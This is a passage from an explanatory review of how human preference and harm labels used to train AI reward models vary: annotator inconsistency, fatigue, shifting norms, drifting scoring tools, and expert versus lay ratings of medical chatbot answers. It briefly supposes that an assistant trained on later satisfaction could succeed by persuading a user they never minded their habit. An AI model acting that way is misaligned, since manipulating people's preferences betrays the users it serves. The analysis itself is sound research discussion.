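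The 56.4 percent figure probably has the same problem on a larger scale. In a robustness check, the same 0.9 threshold produced 43,933 pairs from PRISM instead of 683, and 54.9 percent were inconsistent. PRISM showed up to four answers to each opening message, which gives up to six pairs per conversation, or up to about 48,000 across its 8,011 conversations. If the larger set consists mostly of these pairs, its rate mainly reflects people liking some answers better than others.

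The 673 pairs of harm ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, and these four account for well over half of the 240 inconsistencies. The other three are a fairer test of consistency, because the researchers judged that only the wording differed.

| Request | Average harm score for each wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
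|---|---|---|
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Describe the education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged the two requests equivalent, but a layperson might see maximizing power as an ordinary engineering goal.

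The reactor averages differ by 15 points, so the wording probably influenced people in a shared direction. The app averages are almost equal, which looks more like individual wavering. The study didn't repeat identical prompts, so it can't measure how much of either result is wavering. The Goldman Sachs result also shows that people can look consistent because their scores are near the end of the scale, since two scores near zero can't differ by 30 points.

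### What do the identical repeats show?

The strictest test in the study uses 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified each case.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
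| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a good person can't lead an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

No obvious opinion about greetings would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected all 44 cases for score differences of at least 15 points, so the cases can't show how common such differences are. The 44 cases would be half of all identical repeats if PRISM contained 88, but only one in 20 if it contained 880. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate this rate. One person may also account for several of these cases, since the three scores for the greeting form three pairs.

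The classification is also partly circular. For each case, the researchers asked whether they could imagine someone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, then cited the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. Since they used content to assign the categories, one would expect such a link.

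The way PRISM collected its scores suggests other explanations. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing a number, and had no guidelines on what makes an answer good. After the opening message, they rated two answers from the same model at a time, so some of the identical answers may have appeared together instead of on separate occasions. A plain greeting might also score lower beside a livelier one. And when a user thanks the chatbot for its advice, a polite reply may deserve more credit if the advice was good.

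### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the labels?

To test the effect on combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure of inconsistency for each annotator. They had language models sort the harm prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's scores

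Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the others. The researchers report that excluding high-inconsistency annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, with a score of 50 as the dividing line.

The filter removed half of the annotators. The researchers simulated small projects by drawing five annotators at a time for each prompt. The verdict reversed from that of the full pool on 17 prompts when voters came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. With five voters, some close verdicts would change by chance, and the researchers did not report how many would change if they removed a random half.

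A larger problem is that the ratio doesn't use repeated ratings. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who scores them differently will have a higher variance. Suppose one person scores five violent prompts 95, 97, 98, 100 and 100, and another scores them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. The variances are 3.6 and 450. If each person's scores across all themes have a variance of 900, their ratios are 0.004 and 0.5. The first person looks far more consistent, although each might repeat their own scores exactly a week later.

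Dividing by a person's overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow range everywhere, but not for those who bunch their scores near 100 only when prompts are harmful. This may explain why annotators with low ratios were also the strictest. The reversed verdicts are good evidence that the two halves judged harm differently, but weak evidence that the more lenient half had no real opinion.

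### How stable are choices when researchers plan the repeats?

Researchers get a clearer answer when they decide in advance which items to repeat. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order.

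On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and changed their answers more when the features were more evenly split. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by flipping a coin would depart from their more frequent choice about 34 percent of the time, so people usually had some preference even in the harder comparisons.

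The sample may make people look steadier than they are. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and those who kept coming back may have been more careful.

Keswani and colleagues also modeled how much weight each person gave to the eight features in each session. The 147 people who were steadiest in both their choices and their weights relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or tired of reading eight features. Another 153 people were unsteady in their choices, and their weights changed substantially. The researchers conclude that it's impossible to tell from choices alone why someone changed, which leaves open whether an AI system should follow the earlier or later choices.

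Models each trained on one person's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model that perfectly predicts someone's usual choice will still be wrong whenever that person departs from it. In three of four tests, the models' errors for the unsteady group also increased with the number of comparisons since training. The data span no more than two weeks, so they can't capture changes that take years.

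Researchers less often ask people to judge the same chatbot answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a request from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on stored personal details. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of them. They did so in 73.9 percent of the 46 comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences, so its reported accuracy of 72.8 percent doesn't cover the weaker ones.

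The 68 percent looks much worse than the kidney results, but the two studies count differently. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability *p*, two answers match with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

When *p* is 0.80, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20 percent of the time, as people did on the hardest kidney comparisons, would give matching answers about 68 percent of the time. By this rough calculation, which ignores ties, the chatbot comparisons were about as hard to settle as the hardest kidney comparisons.

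People's ratings can be more consistent when the question leaves less room for taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. But a one-point margin is lenient on such a short scale, and the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference.

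### Could fatigue or mood shift a whole pool?

Collecting more labels averages out inconsistency in individual annotators, but it doesn't remove a shift that the same working conditions cause in many of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such effects. They use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and emotional control while labeling. They suggest that annotators under prolonged strain may start to favor answers that immediately validate the user's feelings.

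Their basic model is

observed preference = usual preference + share of labels made under strain × shift caused by strain

Suppose annotators normally split evenly between a validating answer and another answer. If they make 20 percent of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, its share rises from 50 to 53 percent. A reward model that fits the labels would score it about 0.12 higher than the other answer. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the shift.

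Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderators and safety labelers, who may work for the same vendors as preference annotators. Only one of their five predictions directly concerns annotators' choices. It is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires companies' internal records.

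The remaining predictions are about how finished models behave, for example that they will use an especially validating tone when replying to prompts about trauma or loneliness. A company could also have designed its model to reply that way, so outside auditors couldn't trace the tone to tired or distressed annotators. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning comparable prompts to the beginning or end of annotators' shifts and checking whether their choices differ.

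### Is a wavering choice still usable?

A person who picks answer A 75 percent of the time has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. The Bradley–Terry formula would put A's score ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, above the other answer's, and the gap would be smaller if the person wavered more. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning when someone is weighing real considerations that conflict. The kidney choices seem to fit, since people wavered most where the features conflicted.

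The reply fails when the 75 percent depends on how the developer words the question. Suppose people always choose A under one wording and split evenly under another. If the developer uses both wordings equally often, A wins 75 percent of the time, but with only the second wording it would win 50 percent. A reward model trained on the combined data would learn a lead for A that reflects the mix of wordings.

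It also fails when some annotators have no preference. If half of them always choose A and the other half click at random, A again gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of the votes. The reward model correctly learns that A is preferred but underestimates how firmly people with a preference favor it. If those without a preference tend to click on the left-hand answer, and B appears there more often than A, A's lead shrinks further. It could reverse if most annotators had no preference.

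According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate an answer twice, so a developer usually can't tell from a single label whether a vote for one answer came from a firm preference, a weak one or a random click.

### Which remedies help, and whose views do they remove?

Repeating items is the most direct remedy and costs relatively little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If five annotators each make 2,000 judgments at $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Reversing the order of the answers makes the test stronger, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Reworded items help to find constructed preferences, but it is difficult to write versions that mean the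 same thing, as the reactor prompts show.

An "unsure" option lets annotators who have no opinion say so instead of guessing. If many annotators choose it for the same item, the item or the instructions may be unclear. But annotators who lean toward one answer may also choose it, and the developer then loses a weak but usable preference. Annotators in a hurry could use it to skip difficult items, so developers need to track how often each person chooses it without punishing honest doubt.

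Annotators can interpret the same question differently, and repeating the question can't detect this. Developers can address the problem with concrete rubrics, for example by replacing "helpful" with separate questions about whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment. But a rubric also replaces some of the annotators' judgment with its writer's, because the writer must decide which qualities to include and how much each should count.

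Weighting keeps everyone in the data but gives less influence to people who often contradict themselves. The weights will be imprecise. If someone repeats their choice 80 percent of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so a strict cutoff would exclude some reliable people by chance. Annotators who receive harder items will also look less consistent, so developers should compare people on items of similar difficulty.

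Filtering removes annotators entirely, and many common filters target those whose labels are unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three such methods on subjective tasks. Spammers often labeled in more regular patterns than genuine annotators, so the filters risked removing people with minority opinions while missing spam. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of subjectivity in data annotation, warns that cleaning data after annotation can erase some groups' views. One of its examples is automated filtering that excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates. That example concerns a dataset's content, not its annotators, so it is only indirect evidence about which annotators would be removed.

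A filter based on true repeats is fairer to dissenters because someone who disagrees with everyone else but gives the same answer each time would pass. The inconsistency ratio protects them less, since it can penalize people for distinguishing between mild and serious harm. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, age, race, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so filtering on it probably wouldn't single out a demographic group. It would still remove many of the more lenient annotators, and the researchers did not test whether removing them improves a reward model. Before discarding anyone's labels, a developer can compare the average scores of the people a filter would remove with those of the people it would keep.

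## What happens to labels when social norms change?

People sometimes contradict themselves within days, but what a society or group finds acceptable can also change over years. This slower shift, called norm change, is one reason annotators might call an answer harmless in one decade and harmful in the next. Other possible reasons are that a word in the answer has a new meaning, annotators have broadened what they count as harm, or the company has rewritten its instructions or updated a scoring tool.

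When an old label and a new one differ, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether attitudes have changed or only the labeling instructions have, and the two causes call for different responses. If attitudes have changed, the old label may be out of date, but if only the instructions have changed, people may still hold the same views.

### Changing attitudes and changing words

In the United States, support for same-sex marriage grew from a minority to a majority within about two decades, which is fast enough to matter to anyone who reuses labels for ten years or more. To study longer periods, researchers often have to rely on books. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used English books from 1800 to 1999 to trace attitudes toward ideas such as slavery and democracy.

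They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. With separate embeddings for each decade, they measured whether a word such as "slavery" was closer to the average position of words for virtues or of words for vices. They tested the method on words whose moral category they already knew. With the 1990s embeddings, it correctly classified 90 percent of these words as positive or negative.

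At the start of the period, "slavery" lay on the border between virtue and vice. It moved gradually toward vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved from negative to positive. These results describe what people published, which may differ from what most people believed. Abolitionist authors could have shifted the measure before most other people changed their minds. Enslaved people already opposed slavery, but few of them could publish anything.

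The word "gay" differs because its meaning changed. It came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s, and Xie and colleagues' method classifies it as unrelated to morality until modern times. Someone labeling a sentence about "a gay party" in 1900 would have understood it differently from a reader today, so their labels could differ even if they had the same moral views. The method can't by itself distinguish a change in meaning from a change in moral views, because it records only which words appear near each other. To tell them apart, someone has to read the old texts and work out what the words meant.

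### When clear cases become rare

Annotators may also widen a category because they see fewer obvious examples of it. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in seven experiments with a total of 342 Harvard students. In the simplest experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum fell from 50 percent to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. For a comparison group, it stayed at 50 percent.

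| Question | Participants | Change in the mix | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | Blue dots became rare | Widened |
| Is this dot blue? | 39 | The same, with a warning beforehand | Widened |
| Is this dot blue? | 91 | The same, with some told or paid to be consistent | Widened |
| Is this dot blue? | 37 | Blue dots became rare suddenly for some, gradually for others | Widened |
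| Is this dot blue? | 22 | Blue dots became common | Narrowed |
| Is this face a threat? | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | Widened |
| Should this study go ahead? | 84 | Unethical proposals became rare | Widened |

The last experiment comes closest to safety labeling. Participants acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, volunteers would receive a plant that causes itching, presented as a natural remedy for it. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33 to 4 percent, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones, while the comparison group did not.

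In the third experiment, Levari and colleagues offered some participants a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency, which helped a little. The coefficient for the effect was about 30 percent smaller in this group than among participants with no special instructions, but it was larger among those who were only told to be consistent. The paper presents its results as curves and coefficients, so it gives no simple figure for how many judgments changed.

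Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss an influential explanation called range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them:

judgment = *w* × position in the range + (1 − *w*) × share of items that are milder

Suppose prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in harmfulness, *w* is 0.5, and annotators flag any prompt with a judgment above 0.5. A prompt at 45 gets 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.45, so they don't flag it. Now suppose only 6 percent of prompts come from the upper half of the scale. The prompt at 45 is now more harmful than about 85 percent of the others (0.94 × 0.90). Its judgment rises to 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.65, and annotators flag it, although the prompt is the same and nobody has reconsidered what counts as harm.

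Safety training could produce these conditions. As a model improves, its annotators see fewer clearly harmful answers and may start to flag milder ones. Training on those labels would make the model more cautious, and the next batch of answers would be milder still. This is a conjecture, since none of the seven experiments used chatbot answers. The effect would also apply mainly to harm labels and scores, because an annotator who has come to see both answers in a pair as harmful can still pick the less harmful one.

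Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people less willing to report what they are looking for. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to find abnormal white blood cells, whose share fell from 50 to 20 percent. When participants learned after each image whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to report an abnormal cell, the professionals less so. Reviewing earlier experiments, Lyu and colleagues describe this reluctance as the more consistent effect. People most reliably widen a category when they get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard for it. Annotators who judge whether an answer is harmful often work under similar conditions.

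An AI judge may not shift in the same way. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on sequences in which one category became rare. It missed 39 percent of the rare items and hardly ever applied the rare category too widely, the reverse of what people did in the dot experiments. The network was far simpler than a language model, so the result is weak evidence about the judges developers use. Also, a language model that scores each answer in a fresh conversation has no recent items to compare that answer with.

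### New instructions and new scoring tools

Labels can change because the annotators' instructions changed, even if no one's opinions did. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors different priorities for training and for the final evaluation, and BeaverTails revised its criteria partway through. Anyone comparing labels from before and after such a revision needs to know which instructions the annotators followed.

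Automatic scoring tools change too. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examined the Perspective API, an online service that many researchers used to score how toxic a text was. In 2020, the API had scored a public collection of about 100,000 sentences, each divided into a prompt and a continuation. When the researchers resubmitted the same texts in February 2023, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell 46 percent, from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

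The provider retrained the service from time to time to correct weaknesses and biases, so many of the old scores may have been wrong. The change in scores therefore does not show that society had become more tolerant of insults. The provider did not announce every update, and researchers often compared new scores with old ones without realizing that the tool had changed.

HELM, a public benchmark, scored each language model's text for toxicity when the model was added and did not update the score afterwards. When the benchmark was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models with the same version of the scoring tool. Thirteen models received a different toxicity score and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its output had not changed. The researchers recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever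 a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the older models need to be rescored too.

### Finding out why a label changed

A control set would also help with human labels. A developer could recruit new annotators the same way as the original ones and have them label a sample of old texts using the original instructions, so that rewritten guidelines don't affect the results. Keeping the original mix of clear and borderline cases would help keep annotators from broadening the categories, and asking them to restate each text in their own words would reveal changes in meaning.

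Two groups of annotators rarely agree completely, even when norms haven't changed, so the developer needs two new groups to compare with each other. Suppose their majority labels differ from each other on 12 percent of texts, and each group differs from the original labels on 18 percent. Only the difference, about six points, is evidence of change over time. If some of the original annotators also return, the developer can learn whether individuals changed their minds or whether new annotators brought different views.

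### What does an old dataset do to a newer model?

A reward model trained on old labels keeps predicting old judgments. Suppose 70 percent of annotators preferred answer A to answer B when a developer collected the labels, but only 40 percent would today. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85. A model trained on today's votes would score A about 0.41 lower than B. Training a chatbot with the old reward model still pushes it toward A, and a larger sample of the old votes wouldn't have changed that.

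Adding a few new labels doesn't solve the problem either. If 20 percent of the labels are new, A's share of the combined votes is

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64

so A still wins comfortably. New labels would have to make up more than two thirds of the data to reverse the result. With only 20 percent new labels, the developer would have to count each one more than eight times as much as an old one. Keswani and colleagues note that such weighting suits real changes of view, while random changes call for methods that tolerate noise. If recent annotators were merely tired, giving their labels extra weight would make the model worse.

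Many labels probably age slowly. For example, people's judgments of whether an answer about train times addresses the question are unlikely to change over the decades. Labels are most likely to become outdated on contested moral topics and in close votes, where a modest shift in opinion changes the winner. Old data can stay in use for years. Dsouza and Kovatchev in 2025 and Wu in 2026 both ran experiments on comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made by 2022. A company can override outdated labels with newer written policies, but it first has to notice them.

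### Can a model hold opinion in place?

Opinion can change while a model stays the same. A widely used model might also slow that change, because the people who label data for its next version have been talking to the current one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs through feedback loops. In its mathematical model, lock-in requires that people's beliefs shape the AI system, that the system's answers shape their beliefs, and that people trust those answers too much.

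A simplified example shows why both matter. Suppose everyone is 60 percent confident in a claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their views assigns it the same probability. Its answer adds no evidence, so people should stay at 60 percent. But if they treat the answer as an independent opinion, they multiply their odds by 1.5 and reach 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. A model trained on these new beliefs outputs 69 percent. If people repeat the mistake, they reach 84 percent, and then 96 percent a round later, even though they have no new evidence and the claim may be false.

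The researchers also ran simulations in which a feedback loop made a population's knowledge and values more alike. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions, which they describe as partial support for their hypothesis. That description seems right. The narrowing is consistent with lock-in but doesn't establish that anyone's values became fixed, because a new version may attract different users or change what people use it for, and a person can discuss fewer ideas with a chatbot without believing fewer.

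In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for training methods that take changing values into account. They collected 38 gigabytes of historical text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each of nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts to stand in for the people of the time. They then used a 5,104-item questionnaire to measure each model's values on 19 dimensions.

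The framework contains three challenges. In one, a training method has to keep an AI system close to the values of each new century. Qiu and colleagues point out that a system that only follows opinion still tends to reinforce the status quo, so another challenge rewards the system for anticipating the values of later centuries. The third simulates feedback by having the AI system learn from the stand-in for humanity and then training the stand-in on the system's answers. The researchers compare the resulting path with the historical one to see whether the AI system held humanity back.

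These stand-ins are rough. Each began as a modern model trained on modern text, so the 13th-century version is a Llama 3 with further training on medieval text. Few people in most of those centuries could write, let alone publish. Nine centuries also provide only eight transitions, which is very little data for learning how morality changes.

The scoring rule in the prediction and feedback challenges also rests on the assumption that later values are better. For each century, it gives credit for similarity to that century or any later one, whichever is closest. A system that matched the 21st century perfectly would get full credit every time, while one that matched the 15th would get full credit for the 13th through 15th centuries and less for later ones. If 15th-century people were right about something that we now get wrong, a system that agreed with them would lose points for it.

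### Are newer norms better?

The case for newer norms is strongest where people changed their minds for good reasons. Qiu and colleagues give the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress, and hardly anyone now would want a model trained on the majority view of slavery in 1750. Later generations can also know more, because they have seen the results of a policy that earlier ones could only guess at, or heard from people whom earlier ones ignored.

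A newer norm is not necessarily a better one. Germany's public norms were worse in 1938 than in 1928. Closeness to present values is not a reliable test of progress either. If a society's values drifted at random for 500 years, people at the end, judging each past century by their own values, would find the distant ones strange and the recent ones nearly right, and would conclude that their society had steadily improved.

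A newer, stricter label may come from real insight, or it may come from annotators who stretch the category because they rarely see a serious case. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good or bad that concepts such as bullying and trauma have expanded. They observe that some categories should expand when clear examples are scarce, as when a shopper who finds no yellow bananas settles for speckled ones. Other categories should stay fixed. A police officer, for example, shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. People could reasonably disagree about whether "harmful answer" should expand or stay fixed.

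### Earlier views, later views or considered ones?

A developer with two conflicting sets of labels still has to decide how to use them. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed, which can't be determined from choices alone. In their kidney study, some people came to rely on fewer features. Their earlier choices deserve more weight if they had grown tired, but their later choices deserve more if they had worked out what mattered to them.

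One clear advantage of earlier views is that the AI system can't have influenced them. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them spend less time online. If training counts only how satisfied the person is a year later, the assistant could succeed either by helping them cut back or by persuading them that they never minded. Carroll and colleagues called such preferences "influenceable" in a 2024 paper on changing reward functions, which Keswani and colleagues cite. Relying on the earlier request would keep persuasion from counting as success, but it would also hold people to views they have outgrown for good reasons.

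Later views reflect what people have learned, and they belong to the people who have to live with the system now. But persuasion, fatigue and a narrow range of answers also shape them. A developer could compare labels from heavy chatbot users with labels from people who rarely use chatbots. A difference would suggest influence but not prove it, because the two groups probably differed to begin with.

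The remaining option is to follow the views people would endorse on reflection, with the relevant facts and enough time to think. This standard explains why new evidence should count but fatigue shouldn't. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what someone would think after such reflection. Whoever decides which facts are relevant and how much time is enough could steer the result, and people who reflect carefully may still disagree.

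In a more modest and practical version, a developer could show annotators their old and new labels side by side, tell them what may have caused the change, and ask which label they stand by. An annotator who learns that they began rejecting mild requests only after the serious ones disappeared might return to their earlier standard or decide that the stricter one was right. Wu's experiment is a reason for caution about annotators' explanations, since participants often defended choices they had never made. Keswani and colleagues nevertheless recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices.

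## Why do experts and lay people favour different answers?

Even with plenty of time to reflect, annotators can't take account of facts they don't know. This matters most in fields such as medicine. Expert raters, who have professional training in the subject, may spot a dangerous mistake that lay raters, who don't have that training, would miss. Lay raters may notice other things, such as whether an answer would calm a frightened patient. Most comparisons of the two groups concern medical advice or emotional support, and the qualities in dispute are usually accuracy and empathy.

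### What did clinicians make of ChatGPT's answers?

In a well-known early study, experts strongly preferred the answers they also found kinder, which doesn't fit the natural guess that experts reward accuracy and lay people reward kindness. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public, and put the same questions to ChatGPT, then a few weeks old. Three evaluators compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which.

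| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Answers rated good or very good for information | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

The evaluators were all clinicians and co-authors of the paper, so the result doesn't directly measure what patients prefer. The physicians on the forum were answering strangers for free, and their replies were a quarter as long as ChatGPT's, so part of ChatGPT's lead may come from a general preference for longer answers. The evaluators also gave a single score for information quality, which doesn't separate accuracy from completeness or clarity.

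One question came from someone who had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. ChatGPT advised seeing a professional regardless, explained concussion and gave its own list of warning signs. The three evaluators scored the physician's answer slightly higher for quality (4.67 to 4.33 on a five-point scale) and far lower for empathy (2.33 to 4.67), and all three preferred ChatGPT's answer. The quality gap amounts to one point from one evaluator, but the case shows that clinicians, too, may accept slightly worse information in a much kinder answer.

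Clinicians' verdicts on AI answers depend on how demanding the questions are. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to complex questions about drug treatment, submitted by health professionals, mostly physicians. The evaluators found factual errors in three to eight times as many of ChatGPT's answers as of the physicians'. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may cope with the public's questions but still fall short at a professional level.

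### Patients and doctors on the same answers

A fair comparison of experts and lay people requires both groups to rate the same texts. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited three specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and three patients with the disease. For each of 263 questions, all six compared an answer from a Chinese patient handbook with one from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4 percent of the 1,578 comparisons, and both groups found its answers more complete.

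The doctors rated the handbook as more accurate than ChatGPT. The patients must have leaned slightly toward ChatGPT, because the average accuracy scores across all six raters were almost identical, at 4.11 for the handbook and 4.12 for ChatGPT. This difference is weak evidence that patients miss errors specialists catch, because one unusual rater could produce it in a group of three, and it would not remain statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied elsewhere. The doctors, who were co-authors of the study, may also have recognized the handbook's text, which the patients had not read.

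It isn't clear whether patients found ChatGPT or the handbook more empathetic, because the paper by Yan and colleagues is inconsistent. They report that patients favored the handbook while doctors saw no difference, which would reverse the usual expectation that patients are more easily won over by a chatbot. The text also puts ChatGPT behind on empathy overall, but the averages put it ahead, 4.06 to 3.99. The handbook did clearly better on 20 questions where patients had helped to write the answers. Patients' contributions to the book mainly concerned psychological difficulties, and living with a disease may teach people what a fellow patient needs to hear.

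Patients don't always prefer a chatbot's replies to a physician's. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel found the physicians' and the chatbot's replies to general information requests about equally complete and trustworthy. On medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49 percent of ratings, compared with 7 percent for the physicians' replies. These lay raters could evidently tell the two apart on medical decisions, but the ratings don't show whether they had noticed errors or only vagueness.

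In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a study by Armbruster and colleagues (2024), patients rated ChatGPT above a panel of experts for empathy and usefulness. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis that includes the study, reports that physicians rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. It also found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, though they may not be able to check it.

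Lay raters may mark down a correct answer because it is difficult to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated AI answers to questions phrased as a patient would ask them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With Gemini, Google's model, laypeople had more trust in the answers that physicians scored as more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few to establish either pattern.

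### Would a lay rater notice that an answer is wrong?

Someone on a telemedicine site asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described draining the air with a tube. The reply from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was that the surgery might help but there was no guarantee. Both replies sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know the condition.

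Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested lay judgment with this question and 149 others in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians first judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, and the researchers classed 56 percent as high accuracy and 44 percent as low. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing their source. The scores run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

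| Participants' judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and found them significantly easier to understand. In a separate experiment, participants correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written an answer about half the time. Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers a little above the low-accuracy ones on every measure in the table, so their ratings may have carried some information about accuracy, but not much.

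The accuracy labels need some caution because an answer could be classed as low accuracy without any physician calling it wrong. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether an answer was accurate, and three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough for the low-accuracy label.

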